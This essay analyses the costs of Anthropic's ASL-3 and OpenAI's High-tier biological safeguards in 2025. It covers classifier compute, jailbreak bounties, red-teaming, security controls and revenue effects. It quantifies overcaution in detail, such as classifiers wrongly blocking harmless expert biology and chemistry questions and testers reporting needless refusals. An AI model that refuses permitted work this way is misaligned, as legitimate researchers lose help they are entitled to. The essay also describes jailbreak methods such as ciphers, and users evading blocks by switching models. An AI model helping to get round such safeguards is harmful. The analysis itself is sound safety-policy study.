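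The harmless biology questions probably cost more. A filter that looks for a topic sends every homework question about cells to the reasoning model for a second check, along with the dangerous requests. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with Anthropic's approach, whose first stage looks for attempts to get around the safeguards. OpenAI's e, the share of traffic that gets a second check, therefore depends on how much of its traffic is about biology. If a second check cost half as much as the agent's own work, for instance, it would add 2.5% to the bill when 5% of traffic was about biology, and 10% when 20% was.

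OpenAI's account of these monitors reports their accuracy and their reliability, which was above 99.9% for both monitors, but doesn't give values for a, b or e. Anthropic's percentages can't safely be used instead, because its classifiers don't write out any reasoning and the first stage of its later system costs almost nothing to run.

OpenAI also pays people, including experts on biological threats, to review suspicious accounts. It tested this process on two days of traffic from its own testers, and staff reviewed and banned the accounts by hand. The running cost of reviewing accounts grows with the number of users and doesn't fall just because computing gets cheaper.

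### Testing and bounties

Both companies would have paid for some of their pre-launch tests even if their models had stayed in the lower tier, because their frameworks require them to test every major model for dangerous capabilities. The higher tier adds tests of the safeguards themselves.

Anthropic did much of its safeguard testing through bounties. It offered $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of the ASL-3 classifiers, paying more for jailbreaks that worked on more questions and got better answers. In an earlier public challenge, the few people who succeeded took 50 hours on average, and Anthropic calculated that at that pace the top bounty would pay $520 an hour.

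In practice bounties cost far less per hour, because most people who try don't win much. In the first programme that Sharma and colleagues describe, Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part. They put in an estimated 4,720 hours and Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 an hour. The estimate of hours is loose, and its range implies a rate between $13 and $29. That is very low for skilled security testing, because the testers in effect did much of the work unpaid, in the hope of a prize or out of interest in the problem.

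Anthropic's ASL-2 standard already called for a bounty on universal jailbreaks, so ASL-3 added only the expense of larger prizes and more testing. Anthropic also planned to watch black markets for jailbreaks and said it might pay more if jailbreaks were worth more there than the bounty.

Trials with people new to biology cost more per person, but they are small. Anthropic ran one to test whether a jailbreak an expert had found would help a beginner much. In it, 24 people with technical backgrounds but no experience in biology spent up to 16 hours planning how to obtain a virus. A third had only the internet, a third had an unprotected model, and a third had a protected model with the jailbreak built in. The people with the jailbreak did no better than those with only the internet. At an assumed $100 an hour, the participants' time would have cost less than $40,000, not counting the biosecurity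 specialists who graded the plans.

OpenAI reported its testing in people and hours. Sixteen testers with relevant doctorates attacked the agent's biological safeguards and sent in 179 submissions. Sixteen of these exceeded OpenAI's risk threshold, and OpenAI either fixed the problem before launch or decided the content was acceptable. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours on tests over two weeks. Judging by the number of quizzes, more than 80 people took part in the novice trials on abrin and anthrax. Each had at least a day to get used to the agent and then took two one-hour quizzes. At $100 an hour for ten hours each, the novice trials would have cost somewhat less than $100,000.

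The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, also helped OpenAI through four rounds of attacks and fixes. It saw internal material that an attacker wouldn't have, such as the reasoning of OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI paid its own engineers to fix what the institute found, but the public presumably paid for the institute's time.

Neither company has published a total, but this testing probably cost each of them a few million dollars at most, even with generous allowances for salaries and management. The participants' fees are clearly small compared with the cost of screening every conversation on a popular product.

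Fixing the classifiers after a successful attack also takes little machine time. Anthropic reported that it could create a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another one or two hours, though deploying it could take days. Creating one is fast because language models write most of the training examples. People do the slower and more expensive work. Staff read the reports and decide what to change, outside firms watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen passwords, and someone has to vet each customer that asks for an exemption.

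### Security controls and staff

The tier's effect on costs is hardest to isolate for security, because Anthropic would have protected its weights heavily even if its models had no biological capabilities. Many of the more than 100 new controls are ordinary purchases for such a company. Anthropic lists encryption, single sign-on, hardware keys for logging in, network monitoring, and decoy systems that attract intruders. It also holds several security certifications, such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, that large corporate customers commonly ask for. Anthropic would have needed most of these to sell to banks and hospitals.

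Anthropic lists two-person approval for access to the weights among the enhancements it made for ASL-3, but it probably had some version in place before the tier and then extended or automated it. It had discussed the idea publicly in July 2023, and elsewhere in the same document it refers to its "continued use" of the control. Running the control takes up the time of a second person, who has to review and approve each request, and delays the person requesting access.

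The limits on outbound data are the least conventional of the controls and the most likely to have added costs because of the tier. If the weights took up a terabyte and the limit were one gigabyte an hour, for example, a thief would need about six weeks to get them out. But the limit also applies to employees who need to move large files for good reasons, so the company has to redesign their work or grant exceptions. In May 2025 Anthropic was still working to reduce the exceptions to its security controls. Setting the limits also forced Anthropic to find out how data was leaving its systems, which made intrusions easier to detect.

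Controls like these can also slow down engineers who don't work on security. Anthropic began to require extra reviews for some changes to sensitive code, and it used Claude to help review the routine ones. It said the measures did not significantly slow its engineering, but it published no measurement. A small slowdown would be easy to miss but still expensive. If 1,000 engineers each lost 1% of their time, the company would lose the work of ten people, worth $5 million a year at $500,000 each.

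Other companies may also have borne some of the cost. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent protections, including code review by more than one person and defences against insiders. Large cloud providers already do much of this, so the extra cost to them may have been small.

OpenAI's security spending is just as hard to divide up. The company described its measures as protecting its intellectual property, customer data and model weights together. It has dedicated teams for detecting intrusions, tracking threats and dealing with risks from insiders, as would any large technology company with secrets to protect. OpenAI said its security investments grow with the capabilities of its models in general.

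Anthropic says 5.2% of its staff work in security and related roles, but the cost of the tier includes only the people it would not have employed otherwise. In a company of 1,000 people, 5.2% would be 52 employees, or $26 million a year at the same assumed $500,000 each. If the company would have employed 50 of them anyway, the tier cost it $1 million a year, and if it would have employed 30, the tier cost it $11 million.

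Karnofsky's recollection of the security team's extra staff is some evidence that the policy led to hiring. A share so close to the bottom of the expected 5–10% would also result if the company had hired until it reached the minimum, but it might instead mean that the company had been at about 5% all along.

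## What were users prevented from doing?

Most people who used Claude or ChatGPT in 2025 probably never encountered the new biological safeguards. People who work with viruses or toxins were likely to encounter them much more often, and OpenAI deliberately withheld some kinds of help from them.

### Why biology is hard to screen

A laboratory that makes a vaccine may have to grow, stabilize and sometimes modify a virus. Someone making a biological weapon has to do the same things, and may ask a chatbot about them in the same words. A classifier's only input is the conversation, so it can't determine who is asking or how they will use the answer.

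OpenAI sorts biological requests into three groups. Weaponisation covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. High-risk dual-use biology covers meaningful help with designing, modifying, growing, stabilising or deploying a self-replicating biological agent. Low-risk dual-use biology covers general explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work. Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, compares the groups to red, yellow and green traffic lights.

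ChatGPT agent gives only general answers to requests in the second group, so a vaccine researcher who asks how to grow a particular virus gets a vague answer even when the whole system works as intended. The policy requires that vague answer, so false-positive rates don't include it. A false positive would be an error such as blocking a textbook question about how viruses enter cells. The policy may hinder someone who works on viruses every day more than these errors do.

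*BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) cites earlier work for the claim that AI models refuse hazardous requests largely regardless of the user's intent. Models have little way to judge intent, since anyone can claim to work on vaccines.

Classifiers meant to detect requests about weapons can also flag messages from people who have no interest in biology or chemistry. Attackers use codes to hide what they are asking for, so Sharma and colleagues instructed their prompt classifier to flag every attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the message was about. This chemical weapons filter could therefore have flagged messages from a student practising ciphers for fun.

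### How often the classifiers blocked ordinary users

Anthropic's early classifiers raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues measured this on 5,000 random conversations from free and Pro users of Claude.ai, so it corresponds to about 19 extra refusals. With so few cases, the true increase could plausibly have been from about 0.2 to 0.55 percentage points. The classifiers in this test were for detecting content about chemical weapons, so the result is only indirect evidence about biology.

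The rate also depends heavily on how much inconvenience a developer will accept. The prototype in Anthropic's first bounty programme refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic because the researchers had put robustness first. Better methods cut this to about 1.74% for the same set of prohibited topics. For the chemical-weapons classifiers, the researchers decided in advance how many harmless requests they would block. One limit was an extra 0.5% on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then chose the settings that caught the most attacks within those limits.

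Cunningham and colleagues reported in their 2026 paper that the final system flagged a total of 0.05% of queries during the December deployment. This was a shadow deployment, so the flags did not block anyone.

The final system cut refusals by about a third from the previous generation of classifiers, whose refusal rate the researchers list as 0.073%. The exchange classifier and the two-stage system refused slightly less than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The researchers also compared the final system with the earlier 0.38%, which they described as a refusal rate and not as an increase. That comparison suggests a nearly eightfold improvement, but most of the apparent fall must have come before the 2026 design, or from differences in what the two papers measured.

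When Anthropic announced Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said it had cut false positives by a factor of ten since it first described the classifiers, and by a factor of two since it released Opus 4 in May. If the false-positive rate started at 0.38%, it was about 0.076% when Opus 4 launched and about 0.038% when Sonnet 4.5 launched. These rates are very close to those in the 2026 paper for the previous generation and the exchange classifier. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that early users of Opus 4 were blocked roughly once in every 1,300 requests.

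Some of those blocks were correct, but it's hard to guess what share were mistakes, because few people want to build a weapon and a fair number test the filters out of curiosity.

Part of the improvement may have come from a routine that Sharma and colleagues tried in early experiments. They found harmless subjects that one version of the classifier blocked too often, added them to the list of permitted subjects, and trained the next version on new examples.

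### How a low average can hide a heavy burden

Sharma and colleagues tested the same chemical-weapons classifiers on several kinds of harmless or ordinary material, with very different results.

| Material | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% (increase) |
| WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4% (increase) |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions | 1.50% |
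| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions | 26.05% |

Claude itself had already refused 3.6% of the WildChat chemistry conversations, so the classifiers nearly doubled the refusals. The increase was about nine times as large as the increase for Claude.ai users in general. The classifiers also blocked about one in four harmless questions on GPQA, a set of questions that are hard for anyone without advanced training.

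The researchers think a classifier may not know enough chemistry to tell a difficult harmless question from a dangerous one. They found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while catching the same share of attacks. A developer can therefore block fewer of scientists' harmless questions by spending more on computing. Anthropic saved money by using smaller classifiers in production than in its public jailbreak challenge. It also aimed for a lower false-positive rate in production, and acknowledged that the deployed system might be easier to break as a result.

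A hypothetical example shows how far the average can mislead. Suppose a developer handles a million conversations a day and blocks 0.05% of them, or 500. Only 2,000 of the million come from people who work with viruses or toxins, but those people get 400 of the blocks. In general, if b is the overall block rate, k is the share of all blocks that fall on a group, and g is the group's share of traffic, the block rate for the group is

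b × k / g

Here the block rate for virologists is 0.05% × 0.8 / 0.002, or 20%, so a virologist who has ten conversations a day would be blocked twice a day. The rate for everyone else would be about 0.01%, so someone outside the field with the same usage would be blocked about once in three years.

Tuning the classifier on average traffic doesn't fix this. Cunningham and colleagues set several classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. At that setting, the linear probe, the low-compute first stage of the final system, flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. The probe's score gets slightly more weight than the second classifier's in the final decision, so the final system may refuse harmless scientific requests somewhat more often than its average refusal rate suggests, although the second classifier could also correct many of the probe's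 mistakes.

### Anthropic's tests on biology questions

Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic ran its new classifiers on two sets of questions close to weapons work. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests knowledge as a proxy for what a weapon maker would need to know. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) contains practical virology questions, some with images. The classifiers blocked either the question or the model's answer for 64.6% of WMDP items and 72.3% of VCT items.

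Anthropic was partly aiming for a high score, because it was checking whether the classifiers covered enough dangerous material. It did not expect 100%, because the two tests excluded the most hazardous information. The classifiers blocked every prompt about planning a biological attack from Anthropic's own trial.

Neither test has a correct score. Some of the VCT items that the classifiers let through may have been safe to answer, and others may have been ones they should have blocked. The blocked items include questions that a virologist might reasonably ask when an experiment goes wrong. The classifiers would probably block well under 72.3% of her requests overall, since much of her work with a chatbot would be routine writing, coding and reading. But VCT is a better guide than any average over all users to how often she would be blocked in the work where an expert assistant would help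 her most.

Blocking one of GPQA's biology questions is much more clearly an error. Anthropic reported how often this happened in an experiment on patching a classifier after people find new jailbreaks. It split about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks into an older half and a newer half. It had language models write variations on the older attacks, trained the classifier on them, and tested it on the newer half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%, while the share of GPQA biology questions wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

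The retraining stopped about 105 more of every 1,000 attacks and blocked 36 more of every 1,000 harmless questions. Attacks are much rarer than harmless questions, so the trade is worse than these rates suggest. If harmless expert questions outnumbered attacks by 1,000 to one, about 340 more of them would be blocked for each extra attack stopped. That could still be worth it if the attack was serious enough.

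Anthropic thought it could probably undo the increase by training on more examples of harmless advanced biology. Without that training, a company that often patched its classifiers could unintentionally make them steadily worse for biologists. Anthropic also lists the effect on legitimate users as a factor in choosing how to respond to a jailbreak.

All these rates come from Anthropic. An outsider would need a wide variety of legitimate requests to check them, as a test by Mahaboob Ali and colleagues shows. The tool they built to screen genome-editing plans refused none of 288 legitimate plans. If the plans were independent tests, the true rate of wrongful refusals could still be as high as about 1%. But the plans came from only three templates, and if only the templates count as independent, the upper limit rises to 63%.

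### OpenAI's limits on biology

OpenAI used deliberately hard examples to test the reasoning model that makes the final decision on biology content. Many were borderline cases between low-risk and high-risk biology, and others were jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The model was right about 64.7% of the examples it flagged, and it missed about 16% of the content it should have flagged. These rates don't apply to everyday traffic, which has fewer borderline cases.

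OpenAI's expert testers also reported 25 cases of the agent being needlessly cautious about safe biology. The testers were trying to break the safeguards of a pre-release version, so this number is weak evidence of how often biologists had the same problem in ordinary use. OpenAI expected that where its policy was unclear, the system was more likely to refuse harmless requests than to provide dangerous information.

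Three weeks after the agent's launch, OpenAI applied the same limits to gpt-5-thinking and its smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini, which together handled far more of ChatGPT's ordinary use than the agent did. OpenAI softened the effect with a training method it calls safe completions. Earlier models learned either to help in full or to refuse, while GPT-5 learned to give the most helpful answer the safety policy allows, so a biologist should more often get a partial answer than none. In OpenAI's own comparisons, this made the model considerably more helpful overall than o3. GPT-5 still withheld detailed practical help with dual-use biology.

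With GPT-5, OpenAI also extended the restrictions to its API, which other companies use to build products on its models. It had not previously sold a High-capability model this way. If OpenAI saw repeated requests for harmful biology from one company's product, it would recommend that the company assign each user an identifier, and it might cut off a company that declined. The identifiers would let OpenAI hold back answers to a suspicious user until its monitor had checked them, or ban that user. OpenAI also reserved the right to require payment details or identity details from developers before giving them full access.

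Because of these measures, a start-up that sells software to biologists could get slower answers, need extra engineering and lose a customer whom OpenAI has banned. The biological screening applied even to customers whose contracts stop OpenAI from storing their conversations.

A wrongful ban is much worse for a user than a wrongful block, because a blocked user can rephrase the question, while a banned user loses access to the whole product. OpenAI also takes steps to stop banned users from coming back with a new account. OpenAI's test of its enforcement process, on testers who were attacking the safeguards, shows that the process can catch attackers, but not how often it would ban an innocent researcher who asks many questions about pathogens.

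### Ways around a block

When the classifiers interrupted a conversation with Sonnet 4.5, the user could immediately continue it with Sonnet 4, which Anthropic considered less of a risk for CBRN weapons. The user lost only the difference in quality between the two models. That loss may have been nothing for a simple question that triggered the filter by accident, but it may have been large for a hard question in virology, since the more capable model had helped people noticeably more in Anthropic's own trial on weapons planning.

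Anthropic also prepared explanations for people who were blocked. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* warns that the filters may sometimes flag normal content. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, a similar page for business customers, describes the blocked category as narrow. That description is fair for most customers, but less so for those who work within the category.

Those customers could apply for an exemption from the real-time classifiers' restrictions, which Anthropic granted where a legitimate business need required it. Its staff manually checked each applicant's legitimacy, compliance with Anthropic's policies and information security. After approval, Anthropic continued to monitor how the customer used the model and watched for leaked access keys. Exempted customers also had to meet security requirements, because a thief with a key could get unrestricted answers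 without a jailbreak.

Anthropic argued that the exemptions also made the classifiers safer, because people have less reason to search for jailbreaks if those with legitimate needs can get access openly.

OpenAI planned something similar, a trusted access programme for biodefence and the life sciences. It said it would consider applicants' biosafety and security controls and what they wanted to do. But OpenAI was still building the programme when it launched the agent in July and GPT-5 in August, by which time the programme was called the Life Science Research Special Access Program. At both launches, the restrictions on biologists were in force before the programme was ready. Teran, who praised OpenAI's safeguards overall, asked how the vetting would give qualified researchers the access they needed without weakening security.

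Applying for an exemption also takes time. If an application takes 20 hours of staff time, including the security paperwork, and each block wastes 15 minutes, the exemption has to prevent 80 blocks to make up for the time spent applying. With the 20% block rate from the earlier example and ten conversations a day, a virologist would reach that point in 40 working days. At 3.4%, the rate for chemistry conversations, it would take about 2,350 conversations, or most of a working year. Someone who is blocked only occasionally would lose less time by not applying.

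The vetting also favours established organisations. A drug company already has a legal department, a security team and a biosafety officer to answer the questions. A graduate student or an independent researcher may have none of these, and may find it harder to show a business need.

### Which losses could reach the developer

Users bore most of these losses themselves. A biologist who gets a vague answer from ChatGPT might spend an hour searching the literature, or ask another company's model that one question, and keep her subscription.

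Even if many individuals cancelled, a large developer would lose little revenue. Suppose it has a million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, 2,000 of them work with viruses or toxins, and a quarter of those 2,000 cancel because of the safeguards. The developer would lose 500 subscriptions, or $120,000 a year. The hypothetical developer from earlier would pay $10 million a year to run the classifiers at a 5% overhead, more than 80 times as much.

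The developer could lose far more revenue if large customers left. A drug company, or a software firm that builds laboratory tools on the API, might have a contract worth more than all 500 of those subscriptions, and might take the whole contract elsewhere over a problem in one department. But these customers are also the best placed to get an exemption, and the developer has a commercial reason to help them through the process. Students, independent researchers and small laboratories are more likely to keep being blocked, and the developer would lose little revenue if they left.

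## Did the activations cost revenue?

Anthropic's revenue grew so fast in 2025 that any sales it lost to ASL-3 can't be seen in its revenue figures. A rough estimate puts ASL-3's net cost to the company at about zero to $280 million from the launch of Opus 4 to the end of the year, but most of the inputs are assumptions. OpenAI has disclosed too little for even a rough estimate.

### Revenue and prices in 2025

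Anthropic usually announces its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Companies typically calculate it by multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12 (Willison, 2026). Malik (2025), relaying press reports with unnamed sources, put Anthropic's run rate at nearly $1 billion in December 2024 and $2 billion at the end of March 2025. Perrigo put it at over $2 billion when Opus 4 came out on 22 May, but that figure was probably already out of date, since The Star (2025) reported $3 billion nine days later. Anthropic gave a figure of about $9 billion for the end of the year.

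The company's accounts fit these numbers. Sacra, which researches private companies, cites Anthropic's 2026 IPO prospectus as showing revenue of $4.585 billion in 2025, including $2.545 billion in the first nine months. That leaves $2.04 billion for the last quarter, an annual rate of about $8.2 billion. Revenue was about $0.8 billion in the quarter when Anthropic launched Opus 4, judging by Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), which reports that revenue in the same quarter a year later was more than $11.5 billion, over 14 times as much.

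OpenAI was larger and growing quickly. In May 2025 it was projecting more than $12 billion in revenue for the year, up from $3.7 billion in 2024, according to The Star. It made that projection before launching ChatGPT agent, so the figure can't reflect any effect of the High designation. Revenue from the agent would be hard to isolate anyway, because OpenAI added the agent to existing paid subscriptions.

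Opus 4, the model with the stronger safeguards, had the same list price as Claude 3 Opus, the previous model in that line: $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written. The unchanged price and Amodei's remark that the classifiers cut into margins both suggest that Anthropic absorbed their cost, although it might have charged a little less without them.

### What fast growth can hide

Anthropic's run rate grew from $3 billion to $9 billion in seven months, or about 17% a month. If ASL-3 had cost the company 2% of its sales, its run rate at the end of the year would have been about $9.2 billion without the tier. At that growth rate, Anthropic would have made up the difference in about four days. Its announcements are too imprecise to reveal such a loss. In early 2026, Amodei gave the year-end figure only as $9–10 billion in his interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the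 end of the exponential"*.

A very large loss is much less plausible. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold in 2024, from $100 million to $1 billion, and then nine- or tenfold in 2025. If the safeguards had cost Anthropic half its sales, revenue would otherwise have grown about eighteenfold in 2025, from a base ten times as big as the year before. That is possible, but it would be a strange coincidence if the safeguards had reduced growth to almost exactly the previous year's rate.

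The revenue trend can't be used to measure a smaller loss, because the models also improved. If Opus 4 was better than its predecessor, it could have brought in far more business than the safeguards drove away. There is also no similar company to compare Anthropic with. Alex Clayton, an investor who had looked at more than 200 public software companies, told Reuters that none had grown at this rate. Snowflake, a data company, took six quarters to go from a run rate of $1 billion to $2 billion, according to The Star, while Anthropic took about one.

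### What a week's delay was worth

At a run rate of $2 billion, Anthropic takes in about $38 million a week. At $3 billion, which is probably closer to the actual figure for late May, it takes in $58 million. Delaying Opus 4 by a week would have put only part of this at risk, because existing customers would have kept paying for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic would have lost the extra sales from the new model. If Opus 4 raised sales by 20% immediately, for example, a week's delay at the lower run rate would have cost about $8 million in revenue.

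Anthropic depends heavily on new models. According to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, the prospectus says that new models drive usage and therefore revenue. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. A delay would probably put a smaller share of revenue at risk, because many of those customers had presumably switched from an older Claude model and would have switched a week later if the new one had been a week late.

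The cost would be higher if a late launch also pushed back everything that came after it. Suppose all of Anthropic's growth for the rest of 2025 had happened D days later than it did. The revenue lost by the end of the year would be

(D / 365) × (run rate at the end − run rate at the start)

With a week's delay and a rise from $3 billion to $9 billion, that comes to about $115 million, three times the $38 million. This assumption is pessimistic because later models had their own schedules, and a week's delay to Opus 4 in May need not have delayed Sonnet 4.5 in September.

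At $12 billion a year, OpenAI's weekly revenue was about $230 million. The share at risk from a delay in releasing the agent was probably much smaller than for Opus 4, because the agent was one feature of a product that people already used for many other things.

### A rough estimate for Anthropic

The table below applies the cost formula to Anthropic from 22 May to 31 December 2025. Anthropic's revenue in that period was probably about $3.8 billion, assuming it took in about $0.4 billion in the first quarter. Inputs marked "assumed" are guesses chosen to give a wide range.

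| Term | Low case | High case | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the safeguards (F) | $10 million | $60 million | Assumed: 20 or 120 years of staff time at $500,000 each |
| Computing (h × I) | $8 million | $140 million | Assumed: an overhead of 2% on $400 million, or 10% on $1.4 billion |
| Lost sales (S) | $1 million | $19 million | Assumed: 0.05% or 1% of revenue lost, half of it profit |
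| Delay (D × P) | $0 | $58 million | Assumed: no delay, or one week that pushes back all later growth, with half the lost revenue being profit. Reported: run rates of $3 billion and $9 billion |
| Commercial gain (G) | −$19 million | $0 | Assumed: 1% more revenue, half of it profit, or no gain |
| **Net cost** | **$0** | **$277 million** | |

In the computing row, the low case assumes that Anthropic spent 40 cents of each dollar of revenue on running its models and that a quarter of this spending went to models under ASL-3. The high case assumes 60 cents and 60%. Sonnet 4.5 came under ASL-3 only at the end of September, so a 60% share is probably too high for the whole period. The overheads of 2% and 10% are on either side of the roughly 5% that Amodei gave for some models.

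Anthropic's total computing bill provides a check on the cost of its classifiers. The company spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If all of that had gone to running models under ASL-3, and classifiers had made up 5% of it, the classifiers would have cost $365 million. The real cost must have been a good deal lower, because the total also includes training and research.

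Computing makes up half of the high case, and it could be worth more than Anthropic paid for it. When a company has no spare computing capacity, running classifiers reduces the number of customers it can serve. Anthropic was in this position in early 2026. Amodei said the company had planned for tenfold growth, but revenue and usage grew 80-fold at an annualised rate in the first quarter, which caused "difficulties with compute" (Fortune, 2026). If capacity was already limiting sales in 2025, the 10% overhead in the high case would have cost Anthropic about $230 million in sales, instead of $140 million in computing.

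The high case equals about 6% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The company had an operating loss of around $8 billion that year, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*, which cites the *Financial Times*. A cost of $277 million would be about 3.5% of that loss. That is a lot for a safeguard on one subject, but the company would have made a loss even without it.

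In a 2026 exchange with a critic, Amodei described Anthropic's biology filtering as a real sacrifice, listing it alongside the delay of a later model among the things the company had done for safety. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi agrees that the listed measures had a substantial cost but gives no figures. By then the company had several times as much revenue, so the same percentage cost would have been far more in dollars.

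### Did the safeguards win customers?

In the low case, a 1% gain in revenue offsets all the other costs, so whether ASL-3 brought in any business matters as much as what the classifiers cost to run.

Anthropic has said it believes the market will reward safe and trustworthy AI. But Wang and Soni report that Anthropic told investors in the same prospectus that the returns on its safety investments are unclear, and that it didn't disclose how much it was spending on safety research. Anthropic sells itself as the safe choice, so it has good reason to show investors a return if it can. That it didn't suggests the gain was small or very hard to measure.

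Large businesses care about security when they choose a supplier. Amodei told Patel that a new tool at a big company has to pass legal, security and compliance checks before employees can use it. Stronger protection for the model weights might help with those checks, but a bank is likely to care more about the security of its own data. The biology classifiers are even less likely to matter to it.

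In the same interview, Amodei said that big pharmaceutical companies were among those adopting Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, much faster than they usually adopt new technology. This is more useful evidence about lost customers, because drug companies employ many of the people whom the biology classifiers are most likely to block. If Amodei is right, the classifiers did not stop these companies from buying other products from Anthropic. But he gave no numbers, and a drug company could be buying more of Claude Code while its virologists use something else.

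Safeguards can also protect a company's existing revenue. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning in the prospectus that a serious incident involving any advanced AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Suppose ASL-3 made an incident that would cost Anthropic a year's revenue one percentage point less likely. At $4.6 billion of revenue, half of it profit, that reduction in risk would be worth $23 million a year, more than all the costs in the low case. The one percentage point is a guess, and the benefit is limited because Anthropic's safeguards can't prevent an incident with a competitor's model.

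### Did rivals gain?

Anthropic tried to keep its safeguards from hindering legitimate users, because a less helpful model would have been at a disadvantage against competitors. OpenAI reduced that disadvantage by putting similar restrictions on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, so a biologist who switched from Claude to ChatGPT in August would still have encountered biology filters.

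Not every AI company uses such classifiers, and Amodei worries about a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company saves money by dropping them even though everyone would be better off if all companies kept them. But if classifiers cost 2 cents per dollar of revenue, a competitor without them could charge only about 2% less, and few customers would switch for that. A competitor might gain more by answering questions that Claude blocks, but mainly among the small group of people who ask them.

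Growth at a company with weaker safeguards would not show that weaker safeguards caused it. Open-weight models are an example, because developers can't enforce classifiers on them. Their share of text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, rose from 13% in April 2026 to more than half in August, according to Yeni Şafak, though Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. One Chinese open model cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, so price is a much more likely explanation for the shift than biology filters.

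Anthropic warns in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress in capabilities compared with companies that don't adopt similar ones. Such a slowdown could lead to a far larger loss than any in the table, because a company with a worse model could lose customers in every field. There is no sign of a slowdown in 2025. Anthropic's staff built ASL-3 that year, and the company still released four more major models before the end of it.

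Customers did complain publicly about a later safeguard. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep all prompts and answers from its most powerful models for 30 days, to help it detect cyberattacks. The company acknowledged that this would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success", Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. In August OpenAI announced that eligible customers could have nothing kept, and less than a month later Anthropic revealed that it was working on an alternative, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Businesses can now store the data themselves, under a system that Anthropic developed with more than 100 customers.

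The retention rule affected every business that used those models, including law firms and investment banks that never ask about viruses, while the biology classifiers mostly affected a small group of specialists. That probably explains much of the difference in how customers reacted. But even the retention rule's effect on revenue is unclear. Anthropic's growth slowed to about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, and thezvi lists the rule as one possible cause, along with some unpopular Claude models, a strong new OpenAI model and a seasonal dip.

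Kaplan hoped that the 2025 activation would influence other companies. He told TIME that if Anthropic could constrain itself without taking an economic hit, this could improve safety practices across the industry. As far as outsiders could tell from the revenue figures, Anthropic took no such hit. The figures don't show that other companies acted on this. OpenAI followed within weeks, but it was already working on its own safeguards and would probably have used them regardless of Anthropic's sales.

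### The data that would settle it

Anthropic could measure its lost sales without knowing what its total revenue would have been. It would need to run the classifiers on conversations it still held from before 22 May, match the customers whose requests were flagged with similar customers whose requests weren't, and compare how much each group's spending changed after the launch. If spending rose by 50% among the unflagged customers and by 40% among the flagged ones, the safeguards probably cost Anthropic about 7% of what the flagged group would otherwise have spent (1.4 / 1.5 = 0.93).

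The shadow deployment of December 2025 shows that Anthropic has the tools for this kind of comparison. A randomised test would provide even better evidence. Anthropic could use slightly different blocking thresholds for different groups of harmless-looking accounts and see which group cancelled more often. It might reasonably refuse to weaken a safeguard against biological weapons for a sales experiment, but it could avoid doing so by making the threshold stricter for one group and leaving the others unchanged.

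Other records would supply the remaining terms of the formula. Sales staff often note why a customer signed or declined, and those notes would show how often anyone mentioned ASL-3. Records of blocked Sonnet 4.5 conversations would show how many people continued with Sonnet 4 and how many left. Anthropic's computing bills would replace the widest range in the table with a single number, and the cost of OpenAI's two monitors would do the same for OpenAI.

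## Were costs low because the requirements were drawn narrowly?

A company that writes its own safety standard can lower the cost of meeting it by leaving out expensive requirements. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard doesn't cover theft by employees who have access to the model weights, and its first classifiers covered only one of the four kinds of CBRN weapon. OpenAI published so little about its security that outsiders can't tell what its High tier required in practice. Some of Anthropic's exclusions are justified, but they also saved money, probably more on security than on classifiers.

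### The insider exclusion

The ASL-3 Security Standard lists the attackers against whom Anthropic must be "highly protected". The list includes internal employees, but a footnote qualifies that entry. In version 2.1 of the policy, effective 31 March 2025, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee secretly working for a foreign government.

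Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) replaced that footnote on 14 May, 44 days later and eight days before the launch of Opus 4. The new footnote commits Anthropic to controls only against "basic insider risk", meaning risk from people who have no access to systems that process model weights. Anyone who has standing access to those systems, or can request temporary access, is a "sophisticated" insider and out of scope. The term depends only on access, so an engineer who knows nothing about hacking counts as sophisticated if they can request temporary access.

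Anthropic called this a "minor revision" on its policy page. In its changelog, Anthropic argues that the biological threat comes from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It adds that few employees could steal the weights, so those employees hardly affect the risk. The ASL-3 Security Standard also applies to models that can do the work of a junior AI researcher. With these models, Anthropic mainly worries that the model might sabotage the company's work, which it could do without being stolen.

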